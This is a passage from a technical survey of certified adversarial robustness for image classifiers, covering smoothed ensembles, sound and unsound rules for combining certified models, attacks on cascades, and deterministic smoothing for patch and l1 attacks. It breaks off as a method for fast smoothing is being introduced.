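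Weighted CEAR took 162 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, about five times as long as the single network's 33 seconds. These times are too short to include full certification, but they show how much longer it takes to run five networks instead of one.

### Why the average certified radius can mislead

The average certified radius, which Horváth, Liu and their colleagues use to rank methods, depends heavily on easy images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large average radius if the certifier samples enough noisy copies of each image. Every copy gets the same class, so the certified radius is always the largest the certifier can give for that number of copies, and this maximum rises as the number grows.

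They compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. One always returns the same class, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The other is right on every input, with $p_A = 0.9$.

| Noisy copies | Always the same class | Right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the sample grows, and above 200 copies the useless classifier always ranks higher. At 100,000 copies, the averages would be about 1.91 and 1.26.

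The bias arises because the radius rises steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. With 100,000 copies and $\sigma = 1$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Sun and colleagues found that the leading training methods produced lower $p_A$ on hard images than ordinary noise training did. They then set a new record for average radius on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of $p_A$ instead of the average radius.

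Averaging models can have a similar bias. It raises $p_A$ on images with a positive mean margin and lowers it on images with a negative one, but the images with a negative margin already count as zero in the average radius.

The certified accuracy figures suggest that this does not explain the gain from averaging. For CIFAR-10 models trained only with noise, an ensemble of ten had higher certified accuracy than a single model at every radius that Horváth and colleagues tested, including 69.0% against 65.8% at radius 0 and 29.8% against 22.0% at radius 1.0. The evidence is weaker for SmoothAdv, where the ensemble certified one fewer image out of 500 (0.2 percentage points) at each of radii 0 and 0.5.

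The average radius also doesn't reflect every improvement. Adding the two MACER models to AdvMacer lowered the average radius but raised ordinary accuracy from 58.4% to 65.0%.

### Choosing between a smoothed and an accurate model

Another way to use several models is to choose one for each input. In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) combine a smoothed classifier with a more accurate ordinary network in a system called ACES. A selector chooses the smoothed model if the entropy of that model's class scores (a measure of how evenly they are spread) is below a threshold, and the ordinary network otherwise.

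An attacker could try to change the selector's decision instead of the predicted class, so ACES smooths the selector as well. When the selector chooses the smoothed classifier, the certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the selector's decision and the class. Each of the two bounds gets a failure probability of $\alpha/2$. Inputs that go to the accurate network receive no certificate.

The table shows how the threshold affects accuracy on 500 ImageNet images with $\sigma = 0.5$.

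| Entropy threshold | Ordinary accuracy | Images sent to the smoothed model | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 78.0% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100% | 42.2% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the system is 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network and can certify 28.2% of images correctly at radius 1.0. However, more than half of the images get no certificate, so this setting suits applications that benefit from robust answers but do not need one for every image.

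### Several formulas for one vote

*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) combines certificates for a single smoothed model instead of combining models. The method computes a radius with each of three formulas (the two-class formula of Cohen and colleagues, the Rényi divergence formula of Li and colleagues, and a new one based on differential privacy) and returns the largest radius. This takes almost no extra time because all three formulas use the same votes.

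The largest of the three radii can be used without dividing $\alpha$ by three. Each formula is a fixed function of a lower bound on $p_A$ and, in two of the three, an upper bound on $p_B$, so if those bounds are valid, all three radii are valid. Taking the best result from several separate runs of CERTIFY would require a correction to $\alpha$.

On ImageNet with 10,000 copies, the median radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ was 1.18 with or without the extra formulas. The formulas raised it from 1.57 to 1.59 at $\sigma = 1$ and from 1.49 to 1.76 at $\sigma = 2$. The gains are largest at high noise, where the model is least accurate. Its accuracy was 43% at $\sigma = 1$ and 27% at $\sigma = 2$.

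The general formula of Cohen and colleagues is tight, so this combination is unnecessary. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the general formula is tighter but use the two-class version, as the original experiments did. For $p_A = 0.4$, $p_B = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the two-class formula certifies nothing, the Rényi formula gives a radius of 0.12, and the general formula gives 0.136.

Their certifier also chooses the leading class and calculates its bound from the same sample. Dividing $\alpha$ between the two bounds may therefore not be enough, for the reason Delattre and colleagues gave, and the true failure probability could exceed the stated 0.1%. An invalid bound from sampling can make all three radii too large at once, so agreement between the formulas is not evidence that the certificate is true.

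## Deterministic rules for combining certified models: voting and cascading

Averaging models under noise can enlarge the certified radius, but the certifier still has to estimate a vote by sampling. An ensemble can avoid sampling if each of its models already has a deterministic certificate, for example from a Lipschitz constant. Whether the combined certificate is true then depends only on the rule for combining the models.

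### Two properties of a composition rule

Mangal and colleagues define two properties. Write the output of model $i$ at an input $x$ as a pair $(c_i, s_i)$, where $c_i$ is the class and $s_i$ is 1 if the model's certifier certifies that class within a fixed radius $R$, and 0 otherwise. A rule is query-access if the ensemble's output at $x$ is always the same fixed function $G$ of the $N$ pairs:

$$F(x) = G\big((c_1,s_1),\dots,(c_N,s_N)\big).$$

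Such a rule cannot use the models' class scores, their weights, or their outputs on any other input, but it can combine models of any kind. For example, a neural network can vote with a decision tree even if their certifiers work in different ways.

A rule is soundness-preserving if the ensemble is sound whenever all its constituent models are. This must hold for every set of sound models, so a single counterexample disproves it. A rule that never certifies anything trivially preserves soundness, so the difficulty is to preserve it while certifying many inputs.

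### The voting rule

In the voting rule, the ensemble returns the class with the most votes, whether or not those votes have certificates. Call this class $A$. Let $v(c,1)$ be the number of certified votes for class $c$, and let $u$ be the number of uncertified votes for all classes together, including those for $A$. The ensemble certifies its prediction if

$$v(A,1) > u + v(B,1) \quad \text{for every other class } B.$$

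To prove that this is sound, take any $x'$ within distance $R$ of $x$. Every model with a certificate for $A$ at $x$ still returns $A$ at $x'$, so $A$ gets at least $v(A,1)$ votes. A rival $B$ keeps its certified votes and can gain only from models that had no certificate at $x$, so it gets at most $u + v(B,1)$ votes. This is fewer than $A$ has, so the ensemble still returns $A$. The argument also works if the models have unequal weights, and it is simple enough for a computer to check. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Extended Version, 2025) provides a computer-checked proof for a single network's certifier.

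Suppose an ensemble has five models. Three certify "panda", one returns "panda" without a certificate, and one certifies "gibbon". The ensemble certifies "panda" because $3 > 1 + 1$. Even if the uncertified vote switches to "gibbon", "panda" wins by three votes to two.

If a sixth model is added and returns "panda" without a certificate, five of the six models agree, but the ensemble no longer certifies its answer because $3 > 2 + 1$ is false. An attacker might switch both uncertified votes to "gibbon" and produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule could award to "gibbon".

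Apart from ties, no certificate for this vote can do better with the same information. If $u + v(B,1)$ is larger than $v(A,1)$, there are sound models with these outputs at $x$ whose uncertified votes all switch to $B$ at some nearby $x'$. A looser condition would therefore falsely certify some ensemble.

### The cascade

A cascade runs its models in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer and its certificate. If no model can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last model's answer without a certificate. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong et al. (2018) used cascades, along with other improvements, to reduce certified error (the share of test images without a correct, certified answer) from 5.8% to 3.1% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 80% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10.

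Mangal and colleagues show with two models that the cascading rule is not soundness-preserving, even though every certificate it returns is true of the model that issued it. In a numerical version of their counterexample, the input is a single number and the radius is 1. The first model returns "gibbon" for inputs above $-0.5$ and "panda" for inputs below. The second returns "panda" everywhere.

At 0, the first model returns "gibbon", but its boundary is only 0.5 away, too close for a certificate of radius 1. The second model certifies "panda", so the cascade returns "panda" with a certificate of radius 1. At 0.8, the first model's boundary is 1.3 away, so that model certifies "gibbon" and the cascade returns "gibbon". Both models' certificates are true, but the cascade's answer changes within the radius it certified.

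The error occurs because the cascade's class depends on which models have certificates at the new input. A model's certificate guarantees that its class will not change within $R$, but not that its certifier will still succeed there or that an earlier model's certifier will still fail. In the voting rule, certificates do not affect which class wins, so this problem cannot occur. For the two models above, voting gives no certificate at 0, because $1 > 1$ is false.

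Taking the best of several certificates is safe when they all apply to the same classifier, as with the three radius formulas that Cullen and colleagues use on one smoothed model. The cascade does not meet this condition, because it takes the best of certificates for different classifiers.

### Attacking real cascades

To find out how often real cascades fail, Mangal and colleagues attacked the ones that Wong and colleagues had published. Their attack, CasA, looks for a perturbation that makes a different model in the cascade answer. A model that certifies "gibbon" at $x'$ must also return "gibbon" at $x$, because $x$ is within the radius of $x'$. The attack therefore only has to consider models that disagree with the cascade at $x$, plus the last model, which can answer without a certificate.

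For each of these models, CasA searches for a nearby input at which every earlier model loses its certificate and the chosen model gains one. For the last model, changing the predicted class is enough. Running the certifiers during the search is slow, so CasA usually instead raises the chosen model's score for its class and evens out the earlier models' scores.

The table shows seven of the 15 cascades they tested. "Claimed" is the certified accuracy according to the cascade's own certificates. "False certificates" is the share of correctly classified, certified images for which CasA found an adversarial example. The last column is the cascade's accuracy under attack.

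| Data and radius | Best single model, certified | Cascade, claimed | False certificates | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ 1.58 | 43.52% | 75.58% | 44.72% | 43.46% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 (small network) | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |
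| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 (large network) | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% |

In the first row, the accuracy claimed for the cascade is less than one percentage point higher than the certified accuracy of its best constituent model. Under attack, the cascade classifies only 11.17% of the images correctly, whereas that model is guaranteed to classify at least 95.54% correctly under any attack within the radius.

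The problem was less severe on CIFAR-10, where between 2.7% and 17.7% of the certificates were false and the cascade's accuracy under attack always stayed above the best single model's certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues write that the cascade's accuracy "almost always" falls below the single model's, but in their results this is true of only seven of the eight MNIST cascades and none of the seven CIFAR-10 cascades.

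These results do not prove that the CIFAR-10 cascades are more robust than their best models. The single model's figure is a guaranteed minimum, but the cascade's is the result of only one attack, and a stronger attack might find more errors. On the MNIST cascade at radius 0.3, for example, a slower version of CasA that used the real certifiers lowered accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%.

The cascade makes no random draws, but its certificates are much less reliable than those of CERTIFY, which issues a false one in at most 0.1% of runs at $\alpha = 0.001$. No setting limits the cascade's error rate, and running it again gives the same false certificate. However, its error is a logical one, so two inputs are enough to show that the general rule is unsound, and no failure rate has to be estimated. The proof that voting is sound likewise holds for every set of sound models.

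### What voting can gain

A voting ensemble can certify more inputs than any of its models. Mangal and colleagues give an example with 100 images and three models, each of which correctly classifies and certifies 50. The first covers images 1 to 50, the second 26 to 75, and the third 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. Each of the first 75 images gets two certified votes out of three, which is enough, so the ensemble's certified accuracy is 75%.

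Three models that each correctly certify 50 images can certify at most 75 by voting, because they have 150 correct certified votes in total and each image needs two. If all three models covered the same 50 images, voting would certify only those 50. If each model covered a different third of the images, voting would certify none, while a cascade could report all of them as certified. Voting therefore needs models that differ but whose certified regions overlap.

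Voting also cannot certify a larger radius than the best model does on any given input. If an odd number of models all return the same class, the ensemble can certify any radius that more than half of them certify, so its radius is the median of theirs. For example, radii of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1 give 0.6. Voting can therefore improve on the strongest model overall only on inputs where that model is weak.

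Mangal and colleagues tested voting on the models from the published cascades and on sets of three models they trained themselves. They tried both equal votes and weights learned from data. The table gives certified accuracy for five of the 23 comparisons.

| Models | Best single model | Equal votes | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a cascade: MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.1 | 95.54% | 0.01% | 95.54% |
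| From a cascade: CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | 52.65% | 18.07% | 52.65% |
| Trained separately: MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.1 | 95.61% | 95.56% | 95.54% |
| Trained separately: CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% |
| Trained separately: CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 36/255 | 46.05% | 37.07% | 42.12% |

Voting did not beat the best single model in any of the 23 comparisons. The models from the cascades are poorly suited to voting because Wong and colleagues trained each later model only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The models' certified regions therefore hardly overlap, which explains the 0.01% in the first row.

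The learned weights usually gave one model more than 99% of the vote. When a model has more than half the weight, the ensemble behaves exactly like that model, because the others can neither outvote it nor supply a missing certificate. In four comparisons, the weighted vote did worse than the best single model, although Mangal and colleagues say that learning the weights ensures it does at least as well. In some of these, it did worse because nearly all the weight went to a model other than the best one.

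Mangal and colleagues attribute the separately trained models' results to too much overlap, since the models differed only in their random initialisation and training order. That explanation fits the MNIST results but not the last row of the table. In that row, a cascade of the same three models had a claimed certified accuracy of 52.33%, compared with 37.07% for equal voting. Exactly one model was therefore both correct and certified on at least 15% of the images, so these models differed considerably and overlapped too little.

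The voting rule has a proof but has not yet been shown to improve results on real images. Mangal and colleagues leave open how to train models with the right balance of difference and overlap.

### Other sound combinations

A cascade becomes sound if two conditions are added. The model that answers at $x$ must have a certificate for radius $2R$, and every earlier model must return the same class at $x$, even without a certificate. At any $x'$ within $R$ of $x$, the answering model is still robust within $R$, so an exact certifier will still certify it and no later model will answer. An earlier model may answer instead, but only with the class it returned at $x$. The cascade's class therefore stays the same. The counterexample fails the second condition because its first model returned "gibbon" at 0.

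*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) starts with a training method whose models are robust on only a small share of inputs, and combines several of these models into a cascade that is robust on nearly all inputs. The constituent models again need a larger radius, meaning that they must be robust to a larger set of perturbations than the cascade, and the paper proves that this is necessary. Its guarantee concerns the share of inputs on which an attacker can succeed, while the counterexample by Mangal and colleagues refutes a certificate for each individual input, so the two results can both be true.

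Another solution is to certify the choice of model as well as the class, as ACES does. This stops an attacker from changing which model in the cascade answers. Horváth and colleagues took the design from ACE, a deterministic system that Müller and co-authors published in 2021.

More detailed certificates allow less pessimistic rules. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) deals with attackers who change labels in the training data. The ensemble divides the data into parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote. For each model, a certifier computes how many label changes are needed to switch its vote to each other class. An optimisation then finds the fewest label changes that could overturn the ensemble's vote, in time proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of models.

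Suppose five of seven models vote for one class and two for the only other class. An attacker has to switch two of the five votes to change the result. If switching those votes takes 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 training-label changes respectively, the smallest successful attack needs five changes, so the ensemble is certified against any four. The numbers add up because each model has its own training data, whereas an adversarial perturbation of the input affects every model at once, so the voting rule has to assume that all uncertified votes can switch together.

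### Smoothed models in the voting rule

The constituent models can also be smoothed classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_N$. In that case, we run CERTIFY on each model at $x$ with failure probability $\alpha$ and count the model as certified if its radius is at least $R$. The voting rule then combines the results as before.

The combination rule adds no error of its own, but it cannot correct errors in the constituent certificates. The combined certificate can therefore be false only if at least one constituent certificate is false. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most $N\alpha$, which is 0.005 for five models with $\alpha = 0.001$.

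Each of the five models can use $\alpha = 0.0002$ to bring the total back to 0.001. This reduces the certified radius only slightly. In the panda example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius falls from 0.632 to 0.631, and the ceiling on the radius falls from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.76\sigma$. The larger drawback is the computation needed to run CERTIFY five times.

The bound of $N\alpha$ is often pessimistic, because a vote with a large lead can stay correct even if some certificates are false. If all five models certify "panda", two of those certificates can be false and "panda" still wins by at least three votes to two. The combined certificate can be false only if at least three of the five are false, which has a probability of at most one in 100 million at $\alpha = 0.001$ if the models use independent noise. When exactly three models certify "panda" and the other two have no certificate,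 one false certificate can be enough to make the combined certificate false.

The combined certificate applies to the vote of the ideal classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_N$, which software cannot query. At an attacked input $x'$, software has to run PREDICT for each model instead, and PREDICT may abstain. Abstentions can make the vote return a wrong answer. Suppose three models certify "panda" at $x$, and the other two return "gibbon" at $x'$. The ideal vote is three to two for "panda". But if $x'$ brings two of the "panda" models close to a tie and PREDICT abstains for both, the count is two to one for "gibbon". A program that counts only the returned classes would then answer "gibbon", even though every class PREDICT returned matched that of the corresponding ideal classifier.

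The reasoning behind the voting rule also solves this problem. The program should treat every abstention as a possible vote for any rival, and return a class only if it has more votes than any rival would have with all the abstentions added. A returned class can then differ from the ideal ensemble's only if some run of PREDICT is wrong, which again has a probability of at most $N\alpha$ per query. In the example, the program would abstain because "gibbon" has two votes, while a rival's one vote plus the two abstentions makes three.

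### Voting before or after smoothing

The averaged ensembles of the previous section, such as those of Liu and colleagues, reverse this order by combining the models first and then smoothing the result. As Mangal and colleagues point out, this is not a query-access rule. It uses the constituent models' class probabilities at many noisy inputs, whereas a query-access rule receives only their outputs at $x$, which do not include class probabilities.

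The order of smoothing and voting affects the radius. Suppose there are two classes and $\sigma = 0.5$, and each of three models returns "panda" on 60% of noisy copies. Smoothing each model separately gives three radii of 0.127, and voting on the results gives their median, also 0.127. If the models instead vote on each noisy copy and err independently, the majority is "panda" on 64.8% of copies, and the radius is 0.19. If they all err on the same copies, both methods give 0.127.

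Voting on each copy also needs only one estimate, so $\alpha$ does not have to be divided. However, it cannot use certificates the models already have, and every model must run on the same noisy copies. Separate smoothing lets each model use its own noise level, or a deterministic certifier in place of sampling.

Even an unsound cascade can be the base classifier for smoothing, and its smoothed version then has a valid certificate. This would be slow because the cascade would have to run its certifiers on every noisy copy of the input.

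### Cascades of smoothed models

Smoothing the cascade's models does not remove its logical error, and neither would a smaller $\alpha$ or exact class probabilities. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) corrects the rule for combining the models. Its cascade starts with the model that has the most noise and returns a class if that class wins more than half of the model's vote. Otherwise, the input goes to a model with less noise. The cascade abstains if no class wins a majority in any model.

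Suppose model $k$ answers with class $A$. Let $\underline{p}$ be a lower bound on its probability for $A$, and let $\overline{p}_{j,c}$ be an upper bound on the probability that an earlier model $j$ gives to another class $c$. The certified radius is

$$R = \min\Big\{\sigma_k\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),\;\; \min_{j,\,c}\; \sigma_j\,\Phi^{-1}\big(1-\overline{p}_{j,c}\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the answering model's ordinary radius. The second is the distance within which no earlier model can give a rival class more than half of its vote. An attack may cause an earlier model to answer "panda", but the cascade's class is still "panda".

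Suppose the first model has $\sigma = 1$ and gives "gibbon" a probability of 0.40 and "panda" 0.35, with the rest spread over other classes. No class has a majority, so the cascade uses the second model, which has $\sigma = 0.5$ and gives "panda" a probability of 0.9. The unsound cascade would return the second model's full radius of 0.641. But the first model's probability for "gibbon" could reach one half at a distance of 0.253, so that is the correct radius. Software has to estimate all these probabilities, and the bounds must share $\alpha$.

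On ImageNet, Jeong and Shin combined noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, using 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. All the models share one classifier and one diffusion model, which removes the noise before classification.

| Classifier | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 0.5 | At radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 alone | 78.8% | 61.4% | – |
| σ = 0.50 alone | 65.8% | 52.2% | – |
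| σ = 1.00 alone | 30.6% | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Cascade of all three | 69.0% | 42.4% | 14.6% |

The cascade more than doubles the noisiest model's accuracy at radius 0 and slightly exceeds it at radius 2.0. But at radius 0.5, it certifies fewer images than either of the other two models alone. Jeong and Shin criticise the common practice of plotting the best result at each radius across several noise levels, because no single classifier achieves all those results. A real system has to choose a noise level for each input, and an attacker can try to change that choice. Jeong and Shin also note that later work found no valid certificates in several earlier schemes that made this choice separately for each input.

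Most of the remaining errors come from confidently wrong models. For a smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 1$ on CIFAR-10, cascading reduced the share of images misclassified with at most half of the vote from 43.8% to 5.0%. The share misclassified with a majority rose from 7.6% to 14.5%, because each additional model can give its own confident wrong answer.

Agreement between the models also matters in a cascade. When Jeong and Shin built the CIFAR-10 cascade from classifiers trained separately for each noise level, its certified accuracy at radius 0 was 70.7%, compared with 87.0% for the least noisy classifier alone. With a shared diffusion model, the cascade reached 80.5% and the least noisy classifier alone reached 89.5%.

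## Deterministic certificates without sampling, and what they cost in accuracy

Gaussian smoothing needs sampling because the noise has infinitely many possible values. Derandomised smoothing uses noise with only a few possible values, runs the base classifier on every one, and counts all the votes. The count is exact, so the certificate has no failure probability. The deployed program also computes the smoothed classifier $g$ exactly, so it never abstains for lack of samples and always gives the same answer to a repeated query.

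The hard part is finding a short list of noise values that still supports a proof. Researchers have found such lists for attacks confined to a small square and for attacks bounded in $\ell_1$ distance. For very simple base classifiers, they can compute the Gaussian vote exactly. For $\ell_2$ attacks on a general neural network, the main deterministic alternative is to build a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant instead of using smoothing.

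### Patch attacks

In a patch attack, the attacker chooses the position of one small square in the image and replaces every pixel inside it with content of their choice, like a sticker on a road sign. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, defend against this by showing the base classifier one vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 32 band positions, because a band that runs off the right edge continues at the left. The base classifier classifies all 32 versions, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

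A patch can change only the votes of the bands it touches. If the bands are $s$ pixels wide and the patch is $m$ pixels wide, it touches $m+s-1$ of them. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for class $c$. The prediction $c$ is certified if, for every other class $c'$,

$$n_c \ge n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c > c'] + 2(m+s-1).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c>c']$ is 1 if class $c$ has a higher number than class $c'$ and 0 otherwise. It accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number.

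With bands of width 4 and a patch of width 5, the patch touches any band that starts between three columns before the patch and the patch's last column, which makes eight positions. Suppose "panda" has 22 votes, "gibbon" has 6 and other classes share the remaining 4. In the worst case, all eight touched bands switch from "panda" to "gibbon", which leaves the two classes tied at 14. A lead of 16 is therefore enough only if "panda" wins the tie by having the lower class number. Otherwise, the lead must be at least 17.

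This is the counting argument behind the voting rule for trained models, where every uncertified vote might switch at once. The advantage here is that the geometry of the patch limits the number of switches to eight.

The shape of the attack also keeps the list short. An earlier defence by the same researchers covered attackers who could change any scattered set of pixels. Its base classifier saw 45 randomly chosen pixels out of 784, and there are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose them, so that defence had to sample.

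For 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% ordinary accuracy, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for the earlier certified defence by Chiang and co-authors. On ImageNet, with 42 by 42 patches, certified accuracy was only 13.9% and ordinary accuracy 44.6%. Bands there were 25 pixels wide, so a patch touched 66 of them. In an image 224 pixels wide, the winning class would need a lead of 132 out of 224 votes to be certified.

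Certification took about 0.006 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 2.5 seconds of graphics-card time per ImageNet image.

Levine and Feizi also compared the complete count with a version that sampled 10,000 times from the same bands. With bands of width 4, the complete count certified 57.4% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly and the sampled version 49.6%. Most of this gap comes from the sampled version's use of a common simplification, which treats all other classes as one class, rather than from sampling error. Under this simplification, "panda" needed more than 24 of the 32 votes. If it had 25, 10,000 draws would almost always be enough to confirm that it passed. But an image with 22 votes for "panda" and 6 for "gibbon" fails however many draws the certifier makes. A sampled certifier that also estimated the runner-up's share could recover much of the difference.

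With exact counts, the base classifier can also abstain on a band that contains no useful information, or vote for several classes, because a touched band still changes each class's count by at most one. This raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2% on MNIST, where many bands are all black, but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) applied the band method to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small tiles. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that this significantly improved certified robustness and took less computation, without a substantial loss of ordinary accuracy. The vision transformer paper also describes a rival defence, PatchGuard, as stronger but brittle, because a model prepared for one patch size has no guarantee against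 slightly larger patches. With the band method, a larger patch only raises the required lead, for example from 16 to 24 for a patch 9 pixels wide.

None of these certificates covers an attack that changes every pixel slightly, because such an attack affects every band. When Levine and Feizi tested this kind of attack, their classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### Deterministic smoothing for $\ell_1$ distance

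The $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) replaces additive noise with random thresholds. Each pixel value $x_i$, between 0 and 1, gets a threshold $s_i$ drawn uniformly from 0 to $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at least 0.5 and serves as the noise level. The threshold splits the range of pixel values in two, and the base classifier receives only the midpoint of the part that contains $x_i$. If the threshold is above 1, the range is not split, and the classifier receives 0.5 for any pixel value.

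Suppose an attacker changes $x_i$ by $\delta_i$. The classifier receives a different value at that pixel only if the threshold lies between the old and new values, which happens with probability $|\delta_i|/2\lambda$. By the union bound, the probability that any pixel in the noisy image changes is at most $\|\delta\|_1/2\lambda$. Each class's share of the vote therefore changes by at most this amount, so it has Lipschitz constant $1/2\lambda$ with respect to $\ell_1$ distance.

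The union bound holds even if the thresholds depend on one another, so a certifier can draw a single number and obtain each pixel's threshold by adding a fixed offset, wrapping around at $2\lambda$. Ordinary image files have 255 steps between black and white, and a threshold's effect depends only on which step it falls within. The single number therefore needs only $2\lambda \times 255$ different values, and the certifier can try them all.

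With $\lambda = 1$ there are 510 noisy copies, and each pixel's threshold takes a different one of its 510 possible positions in each copy. Changing one pixel by one brightness level therefore alters exactly one copy. If "panda" gets 459 votes and "gibbon" 51, the lead is 408. Each altered copy can reduce the lead by at most 2, so an attack must change the image by at least 204 brightness levels in total to overturn the vote, which corresponds to an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.8.

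Levine and Feizi report substantially larger $\ell_1$ certificates than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and much faster certification. They attribute the gain to the exact vote, which has no estimation error, and to the base classifier, which performs better with thresholds than with added noise.

The certificate gives little protection in $\ell_2$ distance. An attacker who changes 204 pixel values by one level each moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of only $\sqrt{204}/255 = 0.056$. Gaussian smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ certifies an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.64 when "panda" has the same 90% of the vote.

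### Exact Gaussian smoothing for decision stumps

One can also keep Gaussian noise and simplify the base classifier. A decision stump compares one input feature with a threshold and returns one of two scores. An ensemble of stumps averages these scores and returns class 1 if the average is above one half. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compute the Gaussian vote of such an ensemble without sampling.

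The algorithm first groups the stumps by the feature they use. The total score of a group depends on a single noisy feature, and the bell curve gives the probability of each possible total. The totals of different groups are independent because the noise on different features is independent. The algorithm then adds one group at a time and tracks the probability of every running total.

Suppose three groups score 1 with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and otherwise score 0. After two groups, the running total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.06, 0.38 and 0.56. After the third, it is 2 with probability $0.38 \times 0.6 + 0.56 \times 0.4 = 0.452$ and 3 with probability $0.56 \times 0.6 = 0.336$. Class 1 needs a total of at least 2, so $p_A = 0.788$ and the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.788) = 0.80\sigma$.

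The number of possible totals could grow exponentially with the number of groups. Horváth and colleagues prevent this by rounding every stump's scores to a grid, typically of 100 values. They round the scores when they build the model, so the certificate is exact for the rounded model.

Their ensemble had 89.6% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.8 when distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s, compared with 23.0% for the best earlier method for stumps. For 1s and 5s, the figures were 96.3% and 63.4%. Certifying about 2,000 images took 1.2 seconds.

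On the task with 1s and 5s, using exact computation instead of 100,000 samples, with the same model and everything else fixed, raised the average certified radius by 33.1%. Sampling limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$, but a smoothed stump ensemble is often nearly unanimous on these easy images, so exact probabilities can certify a larger radius. The gain would be much smaller on a harder task.

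The method handles two-class problems and extends to single decision trees, but not to arbitrary ensembles of trees. It is mainly used on tables of medical or financial data, where stumps are popular, while photographs need more complex models.

### Why this fails for Gaussian noise and neural networks

The calculation for stumps works because each group depends on one feature. The first layer of a neural network usually mixes many pixel values, and later layers mix the results again, so the total score doesn't split into independent parts. The certifier must then solve the counting problem that is #P-hard in general.

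The short lists of Levine and Feizi do not work for additive noise either. In both of their methods, a small change to the input leaves most of the noisy copies identical, so any base classifier must return the same votes on those copies. With additive noise, every noisy copy changes when the input changes. The Gaussian theorem gets its guarantee from the overlap between the continuous noise distributions around the original and changed inputs, and a finite list of noise values generally has no such overlap. The constructed example for fixed seeds exploits this lack of overlap.

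Making the noise on different pixels depend on a single number does not help, because the noisy copies would then lie along a curve, and an attacker could move the whole curve sideways until none of the new copies matched an old one. Gaussian smoothing protects against attacks in every direction because its noise spreads in every direction. Covering all directions with a grid is infeasible, because even two noise values per pixel value would give $2^{3072}$ copies of a CIFAR-10 image.

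Levine and Feizi reviewed the deterministic methods available in 2021 and found that each had a limitation. Some dealt with a different kind of attack, and others needed a restricted base classifier, such as a linear model. Kao and co-authors certified $\ell_2$ distance for networks, but their method's running time grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. To make it practical, they smoothed only a low-dimensional layer inside the network and bounded the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers by other means. They did not expect the method to scale to ImageNet.

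Little has changed since. Horváth and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the exact probability cannot be computed efficiently for most base classifiers, and a 2026 paper on fast smoothing starts from the same problem.

### Replacing the samples with a formula

That paper is Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. It avoids running the network on noisy copies by predicting from a single run how the noise would affect the output. If the prediction were a valid lower bound on $p_A$, this would remove most of the cost of smoothing. The method has four steps:

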